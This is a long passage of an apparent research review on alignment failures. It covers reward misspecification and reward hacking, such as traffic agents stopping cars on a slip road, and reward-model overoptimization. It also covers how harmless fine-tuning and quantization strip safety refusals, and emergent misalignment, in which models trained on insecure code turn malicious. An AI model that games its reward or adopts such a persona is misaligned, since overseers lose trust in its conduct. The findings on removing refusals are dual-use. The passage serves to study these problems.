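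Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an agent that wants more of everything people want more of but may trade those things off differently. The agent will end up in a state where it can't increase one of those things without reducing another. They show that any such state, however little people like it, can result from some objective of this kind. In their example, a restaurant's AI cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One possible objective makes it serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

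Testing an objective before release may not catch a small error that does serious damage. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn, which gives four possible outcomes. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but rates the crash at 1 passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the outcomes, yet it will aim for the crash because it rates that outcome highest.

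With four outcomes, people could check them all. Cross and colleagues also prove a result for a world that varies continuously, where no one can check every outcome. Their test requires the agent's ratings to be close to people's for almost all states. However strict the test is, some objective passes it and still leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst possible state. They construct such an objective by taking people's true values and adding a very narrow spike of high value at the worst state.

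The result shows that such objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked objective is not particularly natural, and that they expect the most natural objectives to pass a strict test and suit people well. Training tends to favour simple solutions, but they point out that estimating the risk by treating simpler objectives as more likely could give almost any answer, because the answer depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

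The spike also does damage only when the optimizer is powerful enough to find it. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend research on designs that limit optimization, such as the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction of its options. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 plans, and the one it rates highest would be a disaster. An assistant that always takes the top plan will choose the disaster, while one that chooses at random from the best 100 will choose it 1% of the time, but its plans will score somewhat lower on average.

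Some harmful errors are much less contrived than the spike. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies objectives that reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A program that learns from such choices can treat eating vegetables as valuable in itself.

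Their main example has a common state worth 0, a necessary step worth −1 and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and must wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and a full round takes 100 moves on average, 98 of them spent waiting. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 per round, or 0.99 per move. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the necessary step 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, going round earns 105 per round, or 1.05 per move, but staying at the step earns 5 per move. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per move, the worst possible result.

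A support assistant that gets a small reward for testing lines might keep testing one line and never repair it. The example requires that the assistant can complete a repair only rarely but can keep testing indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect many realistic environments to meet both conditions but have not proved a general theorem.

### Whether more capable agents do worse

The theory does not establish how often such failures happen in practice. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents of different sizes on them, and measured how the agents did on the true reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents got larger, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

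In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the agent for a high average speed. Smaller agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic kept moving fast, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys. The larger agents did worse for the designers because they were better at finding ways to increase the reward.

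The type of flaw seems to have mattered, though nine cases are too few to be sure. Four of the rewards gave a consideration the wrong weight, and only one of these led to a fall as agents got larger. The other five used a different measure, added or left out a consideration, or covered only part of the road, and four of them led to a fall. This fits the calculation with two goods, in which wrong weights did much less damage than an omission.

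Greater capability sometimes helped. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and also scored more points. Most of the nine flawed rewards had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, but agents still exploited several of them.

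### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Developers of language models often use a reward model that has learned to predict people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model optimizes such a reward more and more. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller reward models.

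They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original with a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The true reward followed these formulas:

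best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The number α measures the initial benefit of optimization, and β measures how strongly over-optimization reduces that benefit. Both can depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. In both formulas, the true reward rises to a peak and then declines.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true reward of 0.83. The true reward peaks at 1 with about 148 answers and falls to 0.75 with 22,000, even though the reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

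Part of the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward is luck. If the score is the true quality plus random noise that varies as much as quality does, answers that score 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point above average in true quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, but more slowly than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple noise can't explain why the true reward falls.

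Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. To prevent over-optimization, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

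Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers, when GPT-4's judgements are treated as the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Developers would also like to know how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support, but according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data and did not find an explicit formula for its effect.

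Gao and colleagues' results on the effect of capability differ from Pan and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started better, but it did not over-optimize more. Its true reward peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between predicted and true rewards was almost the same. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' larger agents found entirely new strategies, such as stopping on the slip road, while both language models chose among similar answers.

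The net effect of progress therefore depends on whether reward models improve along with the models they train. A stronger model may find more flaws in a fixed reward, but larger reward models have fewer of them. These experiments are from 2022, so they can't show whether reward hacking has become more or less common in the frontier models of 2026, which are far more capable and work on much longer tasks. Cross and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reward hacking still happened, even under the supervision of an aligned model.

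### A reversed sign

One of the smallest errors a programmer can make in an objective is to reverse its sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers did this by accident while training language models on human judgements. One of their tasks was to continue a text in a positive tone. A change to the code reversed the reward, so training favoured the answers it should have discouraged.

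The bug reversed both the reward and the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model close to natural language. Training therefore preserved the model's ability to write natural language while pushing its tone to be as negative as possible, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, which anyone would recognize as a broken model.

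It is hard to think of a skill that could fail like this. Damage to a model's grammar produces bad sentences, not fluent sentences with the opposite meaning. A model that answers every true-or-false question wrongly must be able to identify the right answers to avoid them so reliably, so the fault is in its objective and not its knowledge. The closest case may be a robot with a reversed compass, which walks in the wrong direction. But the robot can detect that its destination is getting further away, which it can use to discover the fault. A model with a reversed reward gets no such warning, because more negative text increases its reward.

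A reversed sign is nevertheless one of the easier errors to find and correct. People can spot it by reading a few of the model's answers, and may be able to fix it by changing a single character. An objective that omits privacy is harder to catch, because every conversation a reviewer reads could be polite and quick and end with a working connection.

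## Whether fine-tuning and compression damage values before skills

Even a well-chosen objective protects people only while the model keeps pursuing it. Companies often change a model after its developer has finished safety training, by fine-tuning it for their own products or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. In the earlier example of the new routers, such an update barely affected the support assistant's skill but made it close ten times as many tickets early. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in real language models. They want to know the relative fragility of values, which is how much of a trained value a model loses under a given change, compared with how much of a skill.

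Most of these studies use refusals as a proxy for values. The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out.

### One hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on everyday requests paired with helpful answers, with no harmful content or refusals. Another language model judged the fine-tuned models' responses to harmful requests. The researchers also gave the models three ordinary tests: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC-Easy (school science).

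Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which is the strength of one connection. After this fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama's harmful compliance rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent, while its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0. Qwen's harmful compliance rate rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 74.3 to 69.7. A second set of harmless examples had a similar effect on refusals.

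More safety training beforehand did not prevent this. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000, which brought both copies' rate of complying with harmful requests to zero. After training on the same 100 harmless examples, the rate rose to 85.7 percent in the first copy and 59.6 percent in the second. In another copy, which had been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, it rose from zero to 67.0 percent.

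Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, which limits how much the model can change. Training on 100 examples harmed neither refusals nor MMLU scores in the standard Llama, but in the two copies with extra safety training, harmful compliance rose from zero to 24.5 percent in one and 11.0 percent in the other. With 5,000 examples, harmful compliance reached 44.8 percent even in the standard model.

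Earlier researchers had blamed the damage on a few unusual training examples that push the weights directly against the safety training. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on examples that conflicted with its safety training as little as possible. In every version, the model still complied with more than 52 percent of harmful requests. Conflicting examples can make the damage worse, but they are not its only cause.

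### Harm recognized but not refused

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. On this account, a model learns what harmful content is during pretraining, safety training connects that knowledge to refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts the connection while leaving the knowledge intact.

Some of the evidence comes from the layers through which a language model processes text. Researchers can convert the model's state after each layer into scores for possible next words. In the fine-tuned Llama, the scores for words of refusal still rose from layer to layer, but those for words of compliance rose earlier and ended higher.

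Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9 percent of refusal's original lead over compliance. A high figure is expected, because a model chooses its next word from the final layer's state alone, so copying that state would transfer almost any difference between two models. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers' states is more informative, and suggests that the late layers matter most.

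The other evidence is that refusals came back easily. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without further training, making the model begin its answer with an apology reduced harmful compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the copy with more safety training, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the other.

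Ten examples can hardly teach a model what counts as harmful, so the knowledge probably survived. But a model could also pass this test by refusing everything. An answer that begins with an apology is likely to become a refusal, even if the user asked for a cake recipe. Guo and colleagues report exam scores for the restored models but not whether they refused harmless requests.

Llama's exam scores did not recover along with its refusals. In the copy with the most safety training, MMLU was 27.6 after training on the 5,000 examples and 28.1 after further training on the fifty safety examples. This doesn't show that knowledge is harder to restore than refusal, because nobody tried training the model on fifty exam questions.

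### The losses on a common scale

In the standard Llama, 100 examples raised harmful compliance by 69 points and lowered MMLU by less than 14, but these numbers aren't directly comparable. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing will score about 25. A fairer measure is the share of the possible loss that actually happened:

share lost = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − floor)

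After 100 examples, the share lost on MMLU is (68.6 − 55.0) ÷ (68.6 − 25), or 31 percent. Refusals fell from 93.8 to 24.6 percent, so the share lost is 74 percent with a floor of zero. The table gives the shares lost after full fine-tuning of both standard models, with floors of 25 for ARC-Easy and 50 for BoolQ.

| | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
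|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 74% | 69% | 61% | 55% |
| MMLU | 31% | 93% | 9% | 48% |
| ARC-Easy | 21% | 47% | 13% | 27% |
| BoolQ | 25% | 33% | 2% | 23% |

After 100 examples, refusals had fallen the most in both models. After 5,000, Llama had lost more of its above-chance MMLU score (93 percent) than of its refusals (69 percent), but this reversal occurred only on MMLU and only in Llama. Low-rank fine-tuning on 5,000 examples gave mixed results. Llama lost 41 percent of its refusals and 8 percent of its MMLU score, while Qwen lost 2 percent of its refusals and 5 percent of its MMLU score.

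Setting the floor for refusals at zero assumes that a model without any safety training would carry out every harmful request. Such a model might refuse some, or answer too badly for the judge to count the answer as harmful. The lowest refusal rate in any version of Llama was 14.3 percent, so the true floor is probably no higher than that. With a floor of 14.3 percent, the loss on refusals after 5,000 examples becomes 82 percent, which is still less than the loss on MMLU.

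The scale also counts a lost refusal as equal to a lost exam answer. A model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses. If refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance on most harmful requests, a small change in the weights can reverse nearly all of those refusals at once. Exam questions vary in difficulty, so the same change may lose only a few correct answers. A drop in MMLU can also overstate the loss of knowledge, because a model can get worse at handling the multiple-choice format while keeping much of what it learned. Llama still scored 72.6 on BoolQ when its MMLU score was close to guessing.

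A more serious problem is that the training data made the comparison between the two unfair. Every example showed the model doing what a user asked, which could teach it to comply with everything but not to get exam questions wrong. Training on 100 polite refusals to answer exam questions might have produced the opposite result.

Refusals may also be fragile because models learn them late in training, whereas most of what MMLU tests comes from pretraining. Guo and colleagues partly checked this by training the models on two further tasks before the harmless examples. One, a science quiz, is a weak test because Llama scored 92.6 on it before that training. The other was to recall news articles. Qwen's score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with training and fell to 37.9 after the 100 harmless examples, so it lost about a fifth of its gain, much less than its loss of refusals. But Llama gained only 1.6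 points and then lost 6.4, four times its gain.

### Why harmless training might reach refusals at all

Training on everyday requests can affect refusals, which is puzzling because refusal seems to depend on only a few combinations of a model's billions of weights, called directions. If a model had 8 billion weights and refusal depended on 100 directions, a random change to the weights would on average put only one part in 80 million of its squared length into those directions, so it should almost never damage refusals.

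Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out harmless and then turn towards the sensitive directions. Their theory has three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the model's good behaviour depends steeply on a small number of directions and hardly at all on the rest.
- **Initial orthogonality:** at first, fine-tuning pushes the weights almost entirely in other directions.
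- **Curvature coupling:** as those other weights change, the push itself turns towards the sensitive directions.

A model with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose weight x controls how the support assistant talks about routers, and weight y controls how readily it agrees to requests. At the start, only a change in x improves its answers in training. Once the assistant talks fluently about routers, agreeing more readily improves them too, so the push on y grows in proportion to x. If t is the training time and k is the strength of this coupling, then near the start:

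x = t

y = k × t² ÷ 2

Refusals get worse with the square of the change in y. If s is how steeply they depend on it:

damage = s × y² = s × k² × t⁴ ÷ 4

The damage therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. Damage of 0.001 after 10 steps becomes 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40. If training had pushed directly on y from the start, doubling the time would only have multiplied the damage by four. This means a smooth process can look like a sudden collapse, and a developer who keeps the first steps of training away from the sensitive directions gains only temporary protection.

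Springer and colleagues prove this for the early part of training, assuming the three conditions hold. They did not measure the third condition, because doing so would take too much computation, and their main experiments do not test the fourth-power growth. They did find that the sensitivity of safe answers is concentrated in a few directions, and they scored each fine-tuning run by how far it had moved a model along those directions. The score mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the harmless ones in full fine-tuning, but not clearly in low-rank fine-tuning.

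The theory applies to skills as well as values. Springer and colleagues define an "alignment skill" by a set of reference answers and measure it by the probability the model assigns to them. Their examples include medical accuracy and factual correctness as well as refusal. The proofs would still hold if the reference answers were correct solutions to long division problems instead of refusals. The theory therefore explains how fine-tuning can damage something a model has learned, but it predicts that values are more fragile than skills only if values depend more steeply on their sensitive directions or are more strongly coupled to ordinary training.

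Guo and colleagues compared the sensitivity of refusals and science questions in Llama. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. These results fit the claim that refusals are more fragile than skills, but the comparison covers only one skill.

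The rise may also be partly a result of the lost refusals, not their cause. The measure tracks how strongly small changes in the weights affect the log probability of a refusal. That effect is close to zero when a model is nearly certain to refuse, and it tends to grow as refusal becomes less likely. This could also explain why safety training had made refusals roughly 100 times less sensitive in most layers, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with a theory that places safe models where sensitivity is high.

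### Removing and rounding weights

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting some of its weights. According to Springer and colleagues, Boyi Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a particular 3 percent of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3 percent had almost no effect. This was early evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the network. It is weaker evidence that safety is more fragile than capabilities, because those weights were specifically important to safety. A fair comparison would also remove the 3 percent that matter most for arithmetic.

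Random changes to a model's weights seem to do damage in a different order, harming skills before refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, describe earlier work in which ShengYun Peng and colleagues made random changes of increasing size to the weights of several open models. Refusals stayed intact until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed almost completely. Performance on ordinary tasks was best with no change and declined gradually as the changes grew.

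Quantization compresses a model by rounding its numbers. At 4 bits, each number can take only 16 values. Newer methods adjust the model before rounding to keep its output as close as possible to the original model's. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several methods by their average score on 11 general tests and their score on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety.

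| Llama-3.1-8B | General tests | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, not compressed | 67.2 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned, not compressed | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned, two cruder methods | 34.9–36.5 | 36.6–37.5 |
| Fine-tuned, four newer methods | 62.3–65.3 | 51.6–57.5 |
| Fine-tuned, Wee and colleagues' method | 65.5 | 60.1 |

The cruder methods reduced all the models in the comparison to about 36 on SafetyBench and 33 on the general tests, which is probably close to guessing. Counting only the points above those levels, Llama-3.1 lost 19 to 41 percent of its safety score and 8 to 16 percent of its general score under the newer methods. The gap was smaller in the older Llama-2-7B, which lost 8 to 25 percent of its safety score and 7 to 14 percent of its general score.

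The worst of the newer methods brought Llama-3.1's safety score almost back to that of the pretrained model. Wee and colleagues blame these methods' objective, which rewards similar output in general and gives no special weight to safety. Their own method also pushes the compressed model away from the pretrained one wherever the two versions differ most, and it avoided about half of the loss that the best of the newer methods caused. So at least some of the damage comes from leaving safety out of the objective, much like the support assistant's missing concern for privacy. But SafetyBench measures whether a model answers questions correctly, not whether it refuses, so the drop in its SafetyBench score could partly reflect a loss of knowledge.

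### Skills that later training damages as badly

Fine-tuning can severely damage skills too. Bach and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning to train three models on general instructions, then arithmetic, then medicine, then reading comprehension. The table shows each model's arithmetic score after each of the last three stages and its average harmful compliance rate over the stages.

| Model | After arithmetic | After medicine | After reading | Harmful compliance |
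|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 55.3 | 64.5 | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4 | 15.0 | 24.6 | 44.2% |

The medical training cut Qwen3's arithmetic score by 42 percent, but the model still refused more than four fifths of harmful requests on average. Qwen2.5's refusal rate fell more than its arithmetic score. Llama's result is less clear, because its arithmetic score fell by 36 percent and then fully recovered. Each model's scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge barely differed between training methods, even though those methods had very different effects on refusals. Whether values look more fragile than skills therefore depends partly on which skill researchers compare them with.

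Llama and Qwen2.5 recovered even though the reading stage contained no arithmetic exercises, so they had evidently not forgotten how to do the sums. The medical questions were multiple-choice and may have taught the models to answer without working it out first. This resembles Guo and colleagues' account of refusal, in which the knowledge remains but no longer affects the output.

Bach and colleagues found a change to the training data that protected both refusals and arithmetic. The examples with the strongest pull on the weights mostly had very short answers, unlike the longer ones these models usually give. When the researchers trained Qwen3 only on examples with a moderate pull, average harmful compliance dropped from 16.6 to 6.0 percent. Its arithmetic score finished at 61.8 instead of 40.4, although it had started slightly lower, at 69.9. Since the same change reduced both losses, they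 probably share a cause.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied a skill that a model had learned late in training, at the stage when most models learn to refuse. They used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score on competition mathematics from 56.6 to 73.0, then applied low-rank fine-tuning on 25,000 programming examples. Its programming score rose from 57.1 to 62.5, but its mathematics score fell to 42.3, well below where it had started.

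They also developed a training method that makes learned behaviour more durable. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of the current model. Their method considers every model within a certain distance of the current one, as a stand-in for whatever later fine-tuning might produce, and maximizes the lowest average reward among them. For small distances this is roughly:

durable reward = average reward − √(2 × distance × variance of the reward)

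Suppose one model has an average reward of 0.80 with a variance of 0.16, and another has an average reward of 0.78 with a variance of 0.01. At a distance of 0.08, the first has a durable reward of 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 and the second 0.78 − 0.04 = 0.74, so the method ranks the second higher.

With this method, the mathematics score was still 64.5 after training on the programming examples. The method also slowed the loss of refusals when Sabbaghi and colleagues took models they had trained for safety and fine-tuned them on arithmetic or general instructions. The formula is the same whether the reward is for correct proofs or for refusals. They say it is still unknown which abilities are inherently harder to make durable. They also found that larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, forgot less, so results from models with 7 or 8 billion may exaggerate the problem for the largest systems.

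The method of fine-tuning makes an even bigger difference. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and measured how far their scores fell on others, including mathematics and two safety tests. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers written by a larger model, its average score on the other tasks fell by 28 to 39 points. When it learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning, the average fell by at most 3.4 points. These averages combine safety with skills, so they can't show which fell more.

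A separate test of conversation shows that ordinary abilities can disappear completely. Before Llama was trained on number puzzles, judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's in 41.6 percent of cases. The figure fell to zero after Llama learned the puzzles from the larger model's answers, but was 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to whether the model learns from its own answers. Reinforcement learning uses the model's current answers, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does. Training on answers the model generated at the start of each round also reduced forgetting. Guo and colleagues' models learned from answers they had not written, the kind of training that caused the most forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety, though. Sabbaghi and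 colleagues found that using it to make models more helpful still made them refuse somewhat less often.

### Whether refusal stands for values

The refusal rate is a proxy for a model's values and can mislead. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score even if it has no concern for people. For this reason, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained their models on as many harmless requests as harmful ones and rewarded helpful answers to the harmless ones. A model that can no longer write useful instructions may also seem safer. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 75.4 to 71.2 percent as the number of examples rose from 100 to 5,000, while its MMLU score dropped almost to the level of guessing. Some of that small improvement may reflect worse answers rather than more refusals.

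Refusing also takes skill, because a model has to notice that a request is harmful. A model that stops refusing may not have lost a value. Developers want models to be both helpful and harmless, and a hundred examples of helpfulness may have shifted the balance between the two. InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store may have a similar explanation, because its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first.

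Evidence about other values is scarce. Bach and colleagues included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Qwen2.5 scored 38.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on all four subjects. When they used only the 20 percent of examples with the weakest pull on the weights, it scored 50.2, and its average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 8.4 percent instead of 36.7 percent. Truthfulness and refusal worsened together, but TruthfulQA is not a pure test of honesty, because a model also needs to know the facts to do well on it.

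If refusal is only a shallow habit, losing it reveals little about any other values the model has. If it is part of a character the model has learned, as Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant suggests, honesty and consideration should change with it. The quick recovery after ten safety examples fits a shallow habit better, at least when the fine-tuning data is harmless, but the broad effects of emergent misalignment fit a learned character better.

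Under Shah and colleagues' tuning test, a model that refuses again after ten examples never lost the ability to refuse, so its compliance is not a capability failure. Qwen2.5 also regained most of its lost arithmetic without practising any, so that was not a real loss of capability either. In both cases, the model had stopped using an ability it still had. Much of what these experiments count as lost skill may therefore be more similar to what they count as lost values than the labels suggest.

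Refusals matter to the people a model might harm, regardless of what they reveal about its values. Suppose a company used low-rank fine-tuning to train the standard Llama model on 5,000 harmless examples, then checked only its MMLU score. The company would see the score fall from 68.6 to 65.3 and might well release the model, even though it would now carry out 45 percent of harmful requests.

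## How far trained values carry over to new situations

Guo and colleagues' models stopped refusing requests after training on harmless answers. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers with a hidden fault, and the models then behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to the training. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, shows that a change in values can spread far beyond the training data. Researchers have since tried to make good conduct spread in the same way.

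### Insecure code and bad car advice

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions on other subjects. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the assistant passing off bad code as good, and not on the vulnerabilities alone.

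In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

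Training on each set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while training on correct answers never did. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. The mathematics result is especially relevant here because a wrong sum isn't immoral, yet training on wrong sums caused value failures as well as the capability failures one might expect.

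Models can be badly misaligned and still write sensibly. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of their answers were coherent. Coherence is a weak test of capability, though, because a model that writes clear sentences may still have become worse at chemistry.

Losing safety training also doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, all in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version was after the same fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded it for wrong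 answers. Rewards contain no examples of malice, so the model must have already had something like a malicious character.

### The explanation by character

Owain Evans, a co-author of the original study, thinks the training changes which character the model plays, which fits Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that many characters might slip vulnerabilities into someone's code. Generally malicious people are common in the text that models learn from, he argued, but someone who sabotages Python programs and is otherwise kind and honest would be very strange.

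Suppose pretraining gives the general villain a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the narrow saboteur 1 in 100,000. Both are equally likely to write the insecure code, so after training the villain is still 100 times more probable. If the code is teaching material, a helpful teacher would write it too. The teacher was far more probable than either from the start, so the Assistant's character doesn't have to change. Evans stresses that this explanation is incomplete, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

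Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. The researchers trained another network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's state after one layer as a combination of a few features chosen from 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in which that state can change. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning, and tested whether these affected behaviour by adding them to the model's state:

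steered state = original state + strength × feature direction

Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The strongest of these is usually active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. The written reasoning of the o3-mini models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona."

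In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent by strengthening single features, and they could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

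The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on the surface. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5 percent. But Evans warns that such corrections can hide the problem. His team trained a model on a mix of ordinary recipes and some fish and seafood recipes with harmful ingredients. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

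A developer may also miss the early stages of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of correct and wrong answers, and found that misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. The feature linked to questionable characters was already more active when only 5 percent was bad, while the model still passed every test question.

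### Whether narrow training changes skills as widely

Narrow training can damage skills outside its subject. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on the number puzzles made Llama worse at conversation. Narrow datasets that give a model many new skills at once are harder to find. The small models trained on stories about other people's beliefs, for example, did no better on a different set of questions about beliefs.

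One likely reason is that a new skill often requires new knowledge. Training a model on bad car advice won't teach it organic chemistry. But a model can start to act like a villain without learning anything new, because it has already learned how villains talk about money, medicine and politics. On this account, emergent misalignment spreads widely because training selects something the model has already learned. A skill could spread in the same way if the model already had it but rarely used it. The habit of working through a problem before answering might be an example.

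Some apparent losses of skill may be changes of character. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on wrong advice were more likely than the model trained on insecure code to give incorrect answers on a broader set of prompts. The researchers could also make a model produce factual errors by strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire. Such a model may still be capable of giving the right answer, in which case its errors would not be capability failures under Shah and colleagues' definition.

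Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't show that values carry over less well than skills. In these experiments, the wrong values carried over too well.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

If a model takes its characters from pretraining, developers might be able to give it better ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They measured the results with 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

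For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faced a similar choice. The AI chose well in some documents and badly in others. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
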